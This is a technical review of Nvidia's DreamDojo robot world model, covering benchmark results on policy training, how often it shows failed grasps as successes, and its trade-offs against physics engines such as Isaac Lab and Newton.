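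*WorldSample* (2026) keeps the real robot involved throughout training and uses a world model to get more training from each physical rollout. It reached 95 percent success on an insertion task with half as many real steps as the comparison method, and the same success rate on a sorting task with a third fewer. Simulating all the practice would save more real steps, but with *WorldSample* real outcomes continually correct the training.

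### The results from WorldArena 2.0

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena 2.0*, compared seven world models as places to train a policy. Each policy practised in one of the models, and the researchers then tested it in RoboTwin, a simulator with a physics engine. These are some of the success rates with a learned reward model:

| Where the policy practised | Click Bell | Adjust Bottle |
|---|---|---|
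| No reinforcement learning | 43.75% | 55.08% |
| iVideoGPT | 52.53% | 56.25% |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 with actions | 67.38% | 63.48% |
| Ctrl-World | 69.53% | 70.70% |
| WoVR | 75.00% | 67.19% |
| RoboTwin itself | 87.30% | 78.90% |

Training in every world model raised scores, and the best one on each task achieved about two thirds to three quarters of the gain from training in RoboTwin. However, the researchers report the highest score that each policy reached during training, which favours the trained policies. An increase from 55.08 to 56.25 percent could easily come from picking the highest score. They also ran each setup with only one random seed.

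In the last row, RoboTwin is both the practice environment and the test, so no learned model could be expected to beat it. A software simulator loses that advantage when the test is on a real robot. Hou and colleagues cite World-Gymnast as a case where practice in a video model worked better than practice in a software simulator.

Jin and colleagues also tested policies on a real robot that had to lift a bottle. The starting policy completed 10 percent of the task's stages on average, compared with 25 percent after training in WoVR and 30 percent after training in Ctrl-World. Their real-robot tests had only 10 to 20 trials per condition.

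WorldArena 2.0 also runs a public contest. The organisers supply the starting policy and the reward model, entrants supply a world model, and the score is the trained policy's success rate on Adjust Bottle. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) report in *DreamX-Phi 1.0* that on 12 August WoVR+ led with 68.75 percent and their own model tied for second with 67.19 percent. This 1.56-point gap means little, because Ctrl-World's scores on the same task differ by 8.20 points, with 62.50 percent on the leaderboard and 70.70 percent in the benchmark paper.

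### Could a policy train in DreamDojo?

DreamDojo was not among the seven models that Jin and colleagues tested, and none of the training systems above uses it. *DreamAvoid*, which does use DreamDojo on a real robot, lists updating the policy with the generated videos as future work.

The closest evidence comes from *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, which introduces a world model called WorldSync. The researchers trained it on many kinds of action, including failures, then had it generate rollouts, filtered them and used the rest to improve policies. They repeated the procedure with a version of Ctrl-World trained on expert demonstrations. Each success rate comes from 25 trials on a real robot:

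| Task | Starting policy | After practice in Ctrl-World | After practice in WorldSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 48% | 56% | 68% |
| Packing a box | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Moving bread from a toaster | 76% | 84% | 96% |
| Putting pens in a holder | 72% | 64% | 88% |

WorldSync did better on all four tasks, and practice in Ctrl-World may have made the policy worse at the pen task. When the researchers trained DreamDojo on the same wide range of actions, its error in following commands was almost as low as WorldSync's (0.0237 against 0.0234). That makes DreamDojo a promising candidate for this kind of training, but the researchers didn't use it to improve a policy.

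DreamDojo would also need a lot of computing for the large-scale reinforcement learning that Jim Fan has in mind. A single comparison between eight fruit-packing rollouts of 80 seconds each requires 6,400 frames. On one H100, the full 2B model would take about 39 minutes to generate them, and the distilled model about 10. The distilled model is the practical choice, but it is less accurate, which gives a policy more errors to exploit.

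## How faithfully the model shows failed actions

The easiest error for a policy to exploit is a miss that the model shows as a grasp. A world model has a success bias if it tends to show tasks succeeding when the given actions should make them fail. (Some papers call this optimism bias.)

The likely cause is the shortage of failures in robot recordings. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on such data combines two kinds of evidence:

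$$p(v\mid o,a)\;\propto\;p_{\text{prior}}(v\mid o)\cdot p_{\text{residual}}(v\mid o,a)$$

Here $o$ is the starting image, $a$ is the list of commands, $v$ is a possible video, and $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The first factor is how likely the video is given the image alone, and the second is how well the video fits the commands.

An invented example shows how the first factor can outweigh the second. Suppose 98 of 100 recordings that start with a hand near a cup end in a grasp, so the image alone gives odds of 49 to 1 for a grasp. The commands stop the hand a centimetre short, and the second factor favours a miss by 10 to 1. The combined odds are still 4.9 to 1 for a grasp, so the model shows one 83 percent of the time. If 20 of the 100 recordings were failures, the image alone would give odds of only 4 to 1, and the same commands would lower the chance of a grasp to 29 percent.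 Developers can therefore reduce the bias by recording more failures or by making the model respond more precisely to commands.

### MiraBench's sabotaged commands

Yang and colleagues, at Peking University, published their benchmark, MiraBench, in May 2026. They take commands that complete a task and alter them so that the task should fail, while keeping the same starting image. They define optimism bias as

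$$\text{OB}(W)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,Y(\hat v^-,g)\;\middle|\;Y(v^{*-},g)=0\,\right]$$

$W$ is the world model and $g$ is the goal. $\hat v^-$ is the video the model generates from the altered commands, and $v^{*-}$ is what would really happen. $Y$ is 1 if the video shows the robot reaching the goal and 0 if it doesn't. OB is therefore the share of real failures that the model shows as successes, averaged over scenes, goals and kinds of sabotage. MiraBench reports $1-\text{OB}$ as failure preservation, so higher is better.

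Suppose a GR-1 robot has 100 time steps to move an apple into a crate. Its left hand has closed around the apple by step 40 and should hold it until after step 80. The "premature release" test multiplies the hand's commands by 0.02 between those steps, so a finger command of 0.8 drops to 0.016 and the hand opens. The arm keeps moving towards the crate. On a real robot the apple would fall, so $Y(v^{*-},g)=0$. If the generated video shows the apple arriving in the crate anyway, $Y(\hat v^-,g)=1$. A model that showed this in 7 out of 10 such tests would have an optimism bias of 0.7 and a failure preservation of 0.3.

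MiraBench has six kinds of sabotage:

| Sabotage | Change to the commands | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grip | Halves the left hand's commands from 40% of the way through | Object slips |
| Premature release | Cuts them to 2% between 40% and 80% | Object falls on the way |
| Carry slip | Runs them early by a quarter of the clip | Hand opens before the arm arrives |
| Contact oscillation | Shakes both arms during contact | No stable grasp |
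| Wrist tilt | Turns both wrists by 0.8 radians, about 46 degrees | Hand meets the object at the wrong angle |
| Approach overshoot | Scales the left arm's joint commands by 1.3 | Hand goes past the object |

The benchmark relies on basic physics to establish that these attempts would fail. That is reasonable for an open hand, but half-closed fingers might still hold a light apple, and a model that correctly showed this would lose points.

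### DreamDojo's scores on MiraBench

People annotated 906 generated videos, making 16,704 separate judgements. Yang and colleagues used these to check automatic judges based on vision-language models, which agreed with people more than 85 percent of the time. The automatic judges then scored 12 model configurations, including DreamDojo before and after post-training on the GR-1. These are the results for models that take motor commands, out of 100:

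| Model | Object consistency | Consistency after hiding | Laws of motion | Task completion | Object preservation | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo-2B, pretrained only | 21.3 | 58.7 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 90.0 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo-14B, pretrained only | 38.7 | 79.0 | 7.8 | 18.0 | 92.0 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo-2B, post-trained | 43.3 | 64.0 | 25.5 | 92.0 | 98.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo-14B, post-trained | 53.0 | 68.3 | 22.7 | 92.0 | 96.0 | 12.8 |
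| Cosmos-2B, post-trained | 30.5 | 51.0 | 17.0 | 68.0 | 98.0 | 17.5 |
| Cosmos-14B, post-trained | 30.3 | 53.7 | 14.0 | 54.0 | 96.0 | 15.4 |

The first three columns measure physics. They cover whether an object keeps its shape, size, material and colour, whether it is still the same object after something has hidden it, and whether it falls, slides and bounces plausibly. The next two measure action following, and the last measures success bias.

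Post-trained DreamDojo beats Cosmos on all three physics scores. It also has the two highest scores for laws of motion among the 12 configurations, although 25.5 out of 100 is still poor. But it has no clear lead over Cosmos in showing failed actions. Taken literally, its scores mean that the 2B model showed 77 percent of the failed actions as successes, and the 14B model 87 percent. Pretraining on human video, which includes many everyday fumbles, evidently didn't prevent this bias toward success.

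The differences between these models are too small to rank them on how faithfully they show failed actions. Almost all the failure scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests 39 tests per model. The 2B model would then have preserved nine failures and the 14B model five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The scores also probably don't measure exactly what the formula defines. The pretrained-only 14B model completed 18 percent of tasks when the commands were correct, so it is unlikely to have completed 87 percent when they were sabotaged. The tasks in the two tests may differ, but more likely the judges compare each sabotaged video with the same model's normal one. A model that ignores the change in commands would then count as biased even if neither video showed a success. Ignoring commands would still be a serious fault in a simulator, but a different one from showing failed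 actions as successes.

For the same reason, the results are weak evidence for Yang and colleagues' conclusion that post-training on successful demonstrations worsens success bias. Failure preservation fell from 48.7 to 23.1 in the 2B model but stayed at 12.8 in the 14B model. The pretrained-only models also hadn't learned what the GR-1's commands mean, so any failures they showed may have been accidental.

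A smaller pilot study, in which people scored the videos directly, found quite different bias rates, but its text and table contradict each other. Happy Horse, a closed video generator, has a bias rate of 62.1 percent in the text and 35.7 percent in the table. The main results are therefore the better guide, although it is unclear what their failure score measures.

The six configurations that take text instead of motor commands did better on failed actions, scoring from 30.8 to 87.2. Their test was easier because the text describes the failure. A prompt might say that the robot releases the apple before reaching the crate, whereas DreamDojo has to work out that result from a few changed finger angles.

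### WorldOracle's real recordings

MiraBench has no recording of what each sabotaged command would have done. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by replaying the commands from real recordings in seven world models. AgiBot and Nvidia led the benchmark, which appeared in October, and its authors include Shenyuan Gao, DreamDojo's first author.

The test set has 335 recordings of people or robots picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening drawers. Most last about two minutes and contain several attempts. When a person did the task or controlled the robot, about 40 percent of the attempts failed. In the other 60 recordings, a policy controls an AgiBot G2, and the robot moves with the hesitation and jitter that skilled operators mostly avoid.

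Each model receives the first image and the full list of commands, and the benchmark scores its video in four ways:

- Physical state correctness measures whether each attempt ends as it did in reality. GPT-5.5 writes a list of facts from the last real image of the attempt, such as which fruit is in which basket, and checks the generated image against the list.
- Interaction spatial alignment measures whether the arm and the objects are in the right places throughout.
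- Key interaction area fidelity measures image quality around the arm and the objects, ignoring the background.
- Multi-view action coherence measures whether the arm is in the right place in all three camera views. DreamDojo has no score here because it generates only one view.

The robot tests covered five of the seven models. The table gives scores on the AgiBot G2 for the first 30 seconds, then for the whole recording. The overall score is the average of the first three measures.

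| Model | Physical state | Spatial alignment | Key area | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 / 60.3 | 81.4 / 73.5 | 67.6 / 56.2 | 73.9 / 63.3 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 53.1 / 33.4 | 67.4 / 25.3 | 41.4 / 21.1 | 54.0 / 26.6 |
| DreamDojo-2B | 53.3 / 38.0 | 54.0 / 18.1 | 44.4 / 25.2 | 50.6 / 27.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 / 38.3 | 57.1 / 29.4 | 40.5 / 23.5 | 49.6 / 30.4 |
| IRASim | 55.6 / 42.1 | 54.0 / 37.6 | 38.0 / 25.5 | 49.2 / 35.0 |

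DreamDojo is third overall after 30 seconds and fourth over the full two minutes. It ranks the same on the YAM robot, with overall scores of 53.8 and 32.0. GE-Sim 2.0, AgiBot's own simulator, leads in both periods on both robots. Four of the benchmark's authors also worked on GE-Sim 2.0 and five worked on DreamDojo, so a conflict of interest wouldn't favour only one of the two models.

GE-Sim 2.0 has an advantage on AgiBot robots because AgiBot had already trained it on the similar G1. In the first 30 seconds, its lead over the next best model is 20 points on the AgiBot but less than 7 on the YAM. Its strong results may also come from receiving the commands as a picture. The program draws the planned path of each gripper onto the camera image, so the network doesn't have to infer from joint angles where the hand will appear. Duan and colleagues don't credit this design alone, because the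 models also differ in their memory and training data.

DreamDojo's physical state score of 53.3 is weaker than it may seem. For fruit picking, the list of facts can include fruit that the robot never touched, so even a video in which nothing moved would get some points. The score also combines successful and failed attempts, so it doesn't measure how often the model shows failed attempts as successes. Some errors show a success as a failure. In one example, the real robot closed all the drawers, but one stayed open in the generated video.

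Scoring the arm and the objects separately gives the most relevant result for success bias. Every model predicted the arm's position more accurately than the objects' positions. Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 on the arm and 45.4 on the objects, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. A model can evidently show the gripper in roughly the right place, including when it should miss a pear, and still show the pear in the wrong place.

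On the recordings of a policy, DreamDojo's physical state score was 44.4, compared with 62.2 for IRASim and 57.0 for GE-Sim 2.0. The gap between DreamDojo and IRASim is larger than the margin of error. IRASim has 0.7 billion parameters, about a third as many as DreamDojo-2B, and it started from robot recordings, without the human video used to train DreamDojo. These policy recordings most closely match what DreamDojo simulates when it is used to evaluate a policy, although there are only 60 of them.

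DreamDojo's spatial alignment also falls sharply over time, from 54.0 to 18.1. Uncorrected drift from the relative commands may contribute, but IRASim also uses relative commands and a single starting frame, and its score falls only from 54.0 to 37.6.

### Commands that no expert would give

The August 2026 study *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* covered a wider range of commands. Its test, WorldEcho, has 1,750 sets of commands for 50 tasks in the RoboTwin simulator. They consist of commands from expert demonstrations, slightly altered expert commands, expert commands replayed from a different starting state, a policy's own commands, and feasible movements drawn from the robot's whole range. RoboTwin runs them all, so the correct result is known even when the attempt fails.

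A program estimates the position and rotation of each robot hand in the generated video and compares the hand's path with the one in RoboTwin. The main score combines the position and rotation errors into a distance in metres. Videos with serious visual faults, such as a disappearing arm, get a fixed error of 0.3.

The researchers trained six models, including DreamDojo-2B, on expert demonstrations. All six did worse on other commands than on expert ones, with the main error rising by 0.022 to 0.048. Sometimes the picture degraded, and sometimes it looked fine but showed the wrong movement. In one RoboTwin case, the policy's commands failed to pick up a cup, but the world model showed the robot lifting and emptying it.

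Such errors may have contributed to a failed attempt to train a policy. When the researchers trained it partly on videos from Ctrl-World, its success rate on a task that involved rotating a QR code fell from 59 to 46 percent after one round and to 14 percent after two. They then added filters that check each generated video for progress and agreement with the commands. On a different task, these filters rejected more than 80 percent of the videos from both Ctrl-World and WorldSync, and the policies improved.

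WorldSync is the study's proposed remedy. It trains on all five kinds of command and adds two losses. The first makes the network's internal features carry enough information to predict how the robot's hands move. The second uses pairs of clips, $A$ and $B$, that start from the same image but have different commands:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IE}}=\left\|(v^A-v^B)-(x^B-x^A)\right\|^2$$

Here $x^A$ and $x^B$ are the real compressed clips, and $v^A$ and $v^B$ are the network's predictions from the same pure noise. Each prediction should equal the noise minus the clip, so subtracting one prediction from the other cancels the noise. A network that ignores the commands makes the same prediction for both clips, and its penalty is the full squared difference between the real clips. If clip $A$ ends in a grasp and clip $B$ in a miss, that difference includes the position of the cup. Like AFFECT, this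 loss targets how the outcome changes with the commands.

In a smaller comparison, training on the wider range of commands cut WorldSync's main error from 0.0352 to 0.0264, and adding the two losses cut it further to 0.0193. The wider range of commands and the two losses therefore seem to help about equally.

### Slapping, waving and subtle failures

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that DreamDojo is far from perfect at simulating uncommon actions such as slapping and fast waving. They attribute its inflated success rates to its trouble generating subtle failures. They don't publish separate scores for these actions or failures, and their counterfactual test measures only the similarity of whole images.

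Slaps and fast waves are rare in demonstrations, and the frame rate probably also makes them harder to model. At ten frames per second, a hand that waves back and forth three times a second appears in only about three frames per cycle. A slap may begin and end between two frames, so the video shows its effect on the object but not the contact.

Subtle failures are difficult for a different reason. When a pear slips out of a closing gripper, the commands can be almost identical to those of a successful grasp. The outcome may depend on the pear's weight or how slippery its skin is, and the starting image shows neither. A good simulator would show the pear slipping in the right proportion of its videos, but it can't learn that proportion from recordings that leave out the slips.

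Gao and colleagues propose training on policy rollouts as a remedy, but they did not test it. If a developer is already testing the policy on a robot, the rollouts would add such failures to the training data without extra data collection.

The August study provides some evidence that it would help. When its researchers trained DreamDojo on all five kinds of command instead of expert demonstrations alone, with the same number of updates, the results improved:

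| DreamDojo-2B's training data | Main error | Error in the hand's path | Videos without serious visual faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 0.0313 | 0.0210 | 96.29% |
| All five kinds of command | 0.0237 | 0.0151 | 96.97% |

The wider range of commands cut DreamDojo's main error by 24 percent, even though DreamDojo already had the lowest main error of the six models trained on expert data.

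*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* tested what each kind of data adds by introducing one kind at a time to a basic version of WorldSync without the extra losses. Policy rollouts, added last, reduced the main error the most, from 0.0300 to 0.0264. The size of that reduction may depend on the order, and the test includes policy rollouts, which favours a model trained on them.

These scores also measure only how the robot's hands move. If a hand misses a cup, as it should, but the cup rises anyway, the video still gets a perfect movement score. The results are therefore good evidence that varied data makes DreamDojo follow commands better, but only indirect evidence that it reduces success bias.

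*ProWorld* and *DreamTrue* provide more direct evidence. Their success rates became more accurate, though not exact, after training on failures in *ProWorld* and on counterfactual actions in *DreamTrue*.

WorldOracle suggests that training on a modest share of failures isn't enough to make DreamDojo reliable. About 20 percent of the attempts in the AgiBot training data were failed or clumsy, but DreamDojo scored only 53.3 for physical state in the first 30 seconds. Duan and colleagues didn't train a version without the failures, so we can't tell from these scores how much the failures helped. To measure that, researchers could post-train two copies of DreamDojo on equal amounts of data, one with failed policy rollouts and one without, and count how often each shows a grasp when the real robot missed.

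## "Simulation 2.0": learned simulators and physics engines

Jim Fan calls DreamDojo "Simulation 2.0", implying that physics engines are version 1.0. According to The Decoder, DreamDojo turns motor commands into pixels without an engine, meshes (3D models of objects' surfaces) or hand-authored dynamics (rules for how things move). To simulate a cup in a physics engine, a developer supplies its mesh, weight and friction, and the engine uses equations to calculate what happens when a gripper closes on it. DreamDojo instead takes a photograph of the cup and the robot's motor commands, and generates images of what happens.

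Fan also distinguishes how the world behaves from how a particular robot moves. This separation describes a physics engine better than it does DreamDojo. *Isaac Gym*, an Nvidia simulator from 2021, loads robots from standard description files, and replacing one robot with another doesn't change how a cup behaves. DreamDojo's post-training doesn't enforce this separation.

### Fan's two talks

In a talk at Sequoia Capital's AI Ascent event in May 2025, Fan described how simulation might develop. Glasp's summary of the talk, *The Physical Turing Test* (2025), lists three kinds of simulation. A digital twin is an exact copy of a real robot and its surroundings. A digital cousin resembles the real place without copying it, and generative models supply much of the variety. With digital nomads, the robot practises inside worlds generated by a video diffusion model.

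*A Thousand Worlds and Species* (Boels, 2025) covers the same ideas, along with some of Boels's own, and calls the digital twins "Simulation 1.0". Their great strength is speed, since one graphics chip can run 10,000 copies of an environment at once. Humanoids got ten years' worth of walking practice in two hours. Developers also vary gravity, friction and weight between the copies, a technique called domain randomization. A policy that copes with all the variations has a good chance of coping with the real world too. However, people have to build the twins by hand, which is slow and tedious.

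At the next AI Ascent, on 20 April (Sequoia, *AI Ascent 2026*, 2026), Fan argued that robotics needs an equivalent of the coding environments that language-model companies spend heavily on for reinforcement learning. *VLAs are dead, long live World Action Models* (Sugi, 2026) reports that he proposed two sources. One starts with an iPhone photo of a real place, extracts the objects in 3D, and generates endless variations of the scene, called digital cousins. The other is DreamDojo. Under this plan, which Fan summed up as "Compute now equals environment now equals data," policies would train in parallel on a few real robots, in the scanned scenes and in DreamDojo.

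The slogan is half right, because DreamDojo can generate as much robot video as anyone wants from a photo and enough chips, but the video is good training data only where the outcomes are correct. According to Sugi's summary, the model produces sensor states as well as images, but the published version produces only images from one camera.

In the same talk, Fan acknowledged that video models get physics wrong. He joked that Veo 3, Google's video generator, treats geometry as optional when nobody is looking, and called the result "physics slop".

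Jim Fan plans to use physics engines alongside learned simulators, although the name "Simulation 2.0" suggests a replacement. In Paris in July, according to humanoid.guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes* (2026), he called neural world models the new simulator but still planned to scan places with an iPhone and simulate them in Isaac Lab, Nvidia's framework for training robots with physics engines.

### Setting up a scene or a robot

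DreamDojo's clearest advantage over physics engines is in new scenes. A photo of a cluttered kitchen counter might contain 30 objects, and an engine needs the shape, weight and friction of each one the robot could touch. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) notes that these properties may be uncertain, that cameras and robots can differ from their specifications, and that cables and packaging deform in ways that simple models don't capture.

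With DreamDojo, the developer doesn't have to measure objects, but the model still lacks information that a photo doesn't show, such as whether a milk carton is full. A physics engine with the wrong weight gives the wrong result, and so does a video model that infers the weight incorrectly, but in the engine the developer can find the number and correct it.

Physics engines have the advantage for a new robot because they can simulate it from its description file, even if nobody has built it yet. DreamDojo must first be post-trained on recordings of the physical robot.

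### Soft objects and contact forces

Rigid objects are the easiest for physics engines to simulate. Six numbers are enough to give a cup's position and rotation. A cloth can bend anywhere, so an engine might represent it as a grid of 50 by 50 points, which takes 7,500 numbers for the positions alone. Liquids also take a lot of computing, since engines often simulate them as large numbers of particles. DreamDojo does the same amount of computing for a towel or a glass of water as for a wooden block, because it processes the same number of image patches each time.

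Using the same amount of compute for every material doesn't guarantee the same accuracy, and the DreamDojo paper gives no separate scores for soft objects or liquids. Human video contains plenty of both, so DreamDojo may plausibly simulate them well, but this is untested.

Contact forces are a much bigger problem for a video model. Suppose the camera's view is 80 cm wide. At 640 pixels across, each pixel covers 1.25 mm, and the tokenizer compresses every eight pixels into one position covering a centimetre. If a plug has 0.2 mm of play in its socket, the difference between sliding in and jamming is about a sixth of a pixel. The network may still predict the usual outcome, but it has very little visual information about whether a particular plug will jam.

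A physics engine calculates a force at every contact. The documentation for Isaac Lab 3.0 describes a standard contact sensor that any engine connected to the framework must support. The calculated forces aren't exact, because engines simplify contact and the developer may have set the friction incorrectly. But a policy that relies on force readings can still practise with them, whereas DreamDojo provides none.

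Some evidence suggests that touch also helps learned models by giving them information about contact that video lacks. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026) reports that adding touch improved object permanence by 33 percent and compliance with physical laws by 29 percent. Planning with touch raised success on real contact-heavy tasks by up to 35 percent.

### Rewards and repeatable tests

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. In an engine, the program can read the position of every object, so the reward for plugging in a cable might be

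$$r=-\|p_{\text{plug}}-p_{\text{socket}}\|$$

where $p_{\text{plug}}$ and $p_{\text{socket}}$ are the two positions. The reward rises to zero as the plug approaches the socket. *Isaac Gym* (2021) made this very fast by keeping the simulator's state on the graphics chip, where the training program can read and change it directly. The program can therefore also start thousands of attempts with the plug one millimetre from the socket.

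DreamDojo has no list of object positions, so Gao and colleagues relied on human scorers and a separate value model, whose errors add to the world model's own.

Learned simulators and physics engines are both more repeatable than a real robot. A developer can start every policy from exactly the same image, and can save and reuse the random noise that DreamDojo starts from. Wang and colleagues also claim repeatability as an advantage of their Interactive World Simulator.

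A physics engine also lets a developer change one thing at a time. To test whether a policy can handle a slippery floor, they can lower the floor's friction and leave everything else the same. DreamDojo has no friction setting. Different noise may produce a different outcome, but nobody knows which physical property, if any, the change corresponds to. Developers therefore can't directly use domain randomization over weight or friction in DreamDojo.

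### What an hour of practice costs

Ten years is about 87,700 hours, so fitting ten years of walking practice into two hours means simulating about 43,800 seconds of robot time per second of computing. With 10,000 copies running at once, each robot would move at about 4.4 times normal speed. The distilled DreamDojo generates 10.81 frames per second on one H100, or about 1.08 seconds of robot time per second.

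Walking is an easy case for physics engines because walking policies usually need joint and balance readings rather than camera images, and walking involves fewer complicated contacts than handling objects. The table therefore includes two hypothetical cases in which images and harder contacts make the engine 100 or 1,000 times slower. The table is based on the assumption that the walking example used one chip, since Boels doesn't specify the number.

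| Simulator | Robot time per second of computing | Computing time for ten years of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Physics engine, walking | 43,800 seconds | 2 hours |
| Physics engine, 100 times slower | 438 seconds | 8 days |
| Physics engine, 1,000 times slower | 44 seconds | 83 days |
| DreamDojo-2B, distilled | 1.08 seconds | 9.3 years |
| DreamDojo-2B, full | 0.27 seconds | 37 years |

Even in the slowest case, the engine is about 40 times as fast as the distilled DreamDojo. The published speeds may also understate the gap, because *Isaac Lab* (2025) calculates frames per second by dividing simulated steps by the total time for simulation and learning, while DreamDojo's figure covers only video generation. Later world models are faster, but at ten frames per second for each robot, a model that generated 160 frames per second would simulate only 16 robots in real time.

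Engineering time also adds to the cost of a simulation. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour, and an engineer paid $100 an hour needs 40 hours to build and check one scene for a physics engine. The scene then costs $4,000 before anyone runs it. DreamDojo's videos cost about $1.85 per hour of robot time, so $4,000 buys around 2,160 hours, enough for more than 4,800 fruit-packing evaluations of 20 scenes each. At that rate, ten years of robot practice would cost about $162,000.

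These prices are invented, and the calculation leaves out the engine's computing costs and the cost of post-training DreamDojo. But the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. DreamDojo is cheap for trying a policy briefly in many different places, while engines are much cheaper for practising one task millions of times. If scanning cut the engineer's work from 40 hours to four, the break-even point would fall to 216 hours of robot time.

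### Nvidia's work on physics engines

Nvidia is still investing in physics simulation. *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company expanded its Isaac robotics platform, including the simulation tools, at its Berlin conference in October 2026. On 9 November, Nvidia presented Isaac Lab 3.0 at the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin.

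*Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, describes how the use of simulation has shifted from walking to jobs such as aligning gears, connecting cables and assembling small parts. Isaac Lab 3.0 lets developers switch between Nvidia's PhysX engine and Newton, an open-source engine that can model cables, cloth and hands with many joints. One demonstration shows a strawberry deforming in a robot's grip. Developers therefore no longer have to rely on video models to simulate soft objects.

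In a benchmark where simulated robot hands handle objects using camera images, training ran up to 2.5 times as fast in Isaac Lab 3.0 with Newton as in version 2.3 with PhysX. Both the framework and the engine changed, so the benchmark doesn't show how much of the speedup came from Newton.

AI agents can now set up training environments in Isaac Lab from ready-made 3D objects, which addresses the tedious work Fan complained about. The company MicroAGI uses agents to build and calibrate a simulation of swapping Ethernet cables, then trains a policy for the YAM arm in that simulation. A physics engine makes sense for a task that depends on fractions of a millimetre, although Docca gives no success rate.

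### Rebuilding real scenes

World Labs, a company that develops 3D world models, is trying to make accurate simulations cheaper to build. In July 2026 it acquired SceniX, a robotics simulation company, whose method it calls real-to-sim-to-real. The process has three main steps:

1. The developers record the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task.
2. Software rebuilds the task as an interactive simulation, using different modelling techniques for different parts of the scene.
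3. The developers vary the clutter, lighting, physics and camera position, train a policy on the variations, and run it on the real robot.

Running the same commands in the rebuilt world and in reality shows how closely the two match. In one demonstration, two robot arms pack a box in both, and the objects move in nearly the same way. This is a good test because the commands are fixed, whereas a policy that reacted to the simulator's errors could mask them.

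World Labs reports that policies trained entirely in these simulations work on real robots, and that simulated tests predict which policies will do better and where they will fail. It describes this as learning with "zero real-world training data", which is true of the policy, but the simulation starts from real recordings. The company says that such policies transfer across diverse robots and tasks "for the first time". This claim can only be about the breadth of the results, since Boels had already described direct transfer for robot hands, robot dogs and humanoids in 2025.

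World Labs also argues that even an internet-sized collection of video doesn't systematically cover the objects, physical properties and failures that a robot must handle. DreamDojo's trouble with failed grasps fits this argument. A rebuilt simulation can include as many failures as the developer wants, if it models the physics of those failures correctly.

Moonlake AI takes a related position on virtual worlds in general, and trains agents to build on game engines. Latent Space, a technology podcast, contrasts this with Google's Genie 3, a video world model in which characters can pass through terrain and most objects don't respond. These complaints concern a game-like system, though, and a robot simulator such as DreamDojo at least trains on people and robots handling objects.

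### Learning physics in three dimensions

A simulator that learns its physics from data doesn't have to work in flat images. In *DepthWorld*, Bardhan, Sivic and Petrik (2026) argue that ordinary video models can produce frames that each look right but don't fit together into one 3D world. Their model predicts depth as well as colour.

The 3D World Simulator turns depth-camera images into a cloud of points, compresses the cloud into a 3D grid, and predicts how the robot's actions will change the grid. It then converts the predicted grid into points, images from any angle, and readings from touch sensors on the robot's fingertips. It meets part of Fan's definition because it has no hand-written dynamics, but unlike DreamDojo, it keeps an explicit record of where things are.

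Wang and colleagues trained it on about two hours of recordings for each of six tasks, including folding cloth, threading rope and fitting a plug into a socket. They compared it with three video models over 200 frames. Its squared pixel error was about 46 percent lower than the best model's, its error in the objects' shapes 28 percent lower, and its error in touch 37 percent lower. The comparison included the Cosmos model but not DreamDojo, and Cosmos had to generate four views and depth in a single image, which it wasn't designed to do.

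The researchers also tested whether demonstrations collected in the simulator can train policies, a test that DreamDojo lacks. For each of three tasks, they collected 100 demonstrations in the simulator and 100 on the real robot, and trained four kinds of policy on each set. On the plug task, the simulated demonstrations worked about as well as the real ones. Policies with simulated touch also did much better than policies trained on real images without touch, which is strong evidence that the predicted touch is useful.

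The model's range is small, however. Its workspace for these tasks measures 52 by 32 by 28 cm, about the size of a large microwave oven. A second version, trained on 198 everyday objects, predicted the shapes of unfamiliar objects better than the earlier 3D models did, but its images of them were worse than the best rival's. DreamDojo covers far more kinds of scene but has much less information about each.

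### Where Fan's claim holds

For walking and balancing, "Simulation 2.0" is a poor description of DreamDojo, because physics engines already train these skills well and are thousands of times faster. Engines are also better for precise assembly for now, because it depends on forces and distances that DreamDojo's images barely capture.

The claim is strongest for testing policies on everyday tasks in varied scenes. Photographing 200 kitchens is much less work than building them in a physics engine, and a developer who only wants to rank policies doesn't need exact forces. But DreamDojo's near-perfect ranking comes from one task, and later tests on other tasks went much worse.

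Neither DreamDojo nor Newton is clearly better at simulating soft objects. DreamDojo's training data includes a huge variety of cloth and food, while Newton can model some of these materials with equations a developer can adjust. A direct comparison on folding laundry would be more informative than general arguments about learned simulators and physics engines.

Fan's claim is most ambitious for reinforcement learning, where the evidence is also the most mixed. World-Gymnast found, in one case, that training in a video model worked better than training in a software simulator, so a learned simulator's realism can outweigh its errors. But DreamDojo's speed restricts how much a policy can train in it, and its bias toward predicting success can lead the policy to learn movements that miss.

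Combining learned simulators with physics engines looks more promising for training robots than using either alone. In Nvidia's own Cosmos 3 Sim-Transfer, a physics engine computes the contacts and a video model supplies realistic images. Developers can read object positions from the engine to compute rewards, and they don't have to make every surface look real by hand. This approach still needs an engine and 3D models, which Fan's definition of "Simulation 2.0" excludes.

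## What Nvidia released and how it fits the company's robotics plans

Nvidia published DreamDojo's code and weights, so outside developers can run the model, test it and adapt it to their own robots. They can't rebuild it from scratch, though, because the list of released files omits nearly all the human video used to train it.

### What can be downloaded

The table shows the releases that Gao and colleagues listed in the README next to the code as of August 2026. A dash means the README gives no separate terms.

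| Part of DreamDojo | On the list? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Code for pretraining and post-training | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Pretrained and post-trained weights, 2B and 14B | Yes | Nvidia Open Model License |
| GR-1 post-training recordings | Yes | – |
| Evaluation sets | Yes | – |
| Code for distillation and teleoperation | No | – |
| DreamDojo-HV and In-lab video | No | – |

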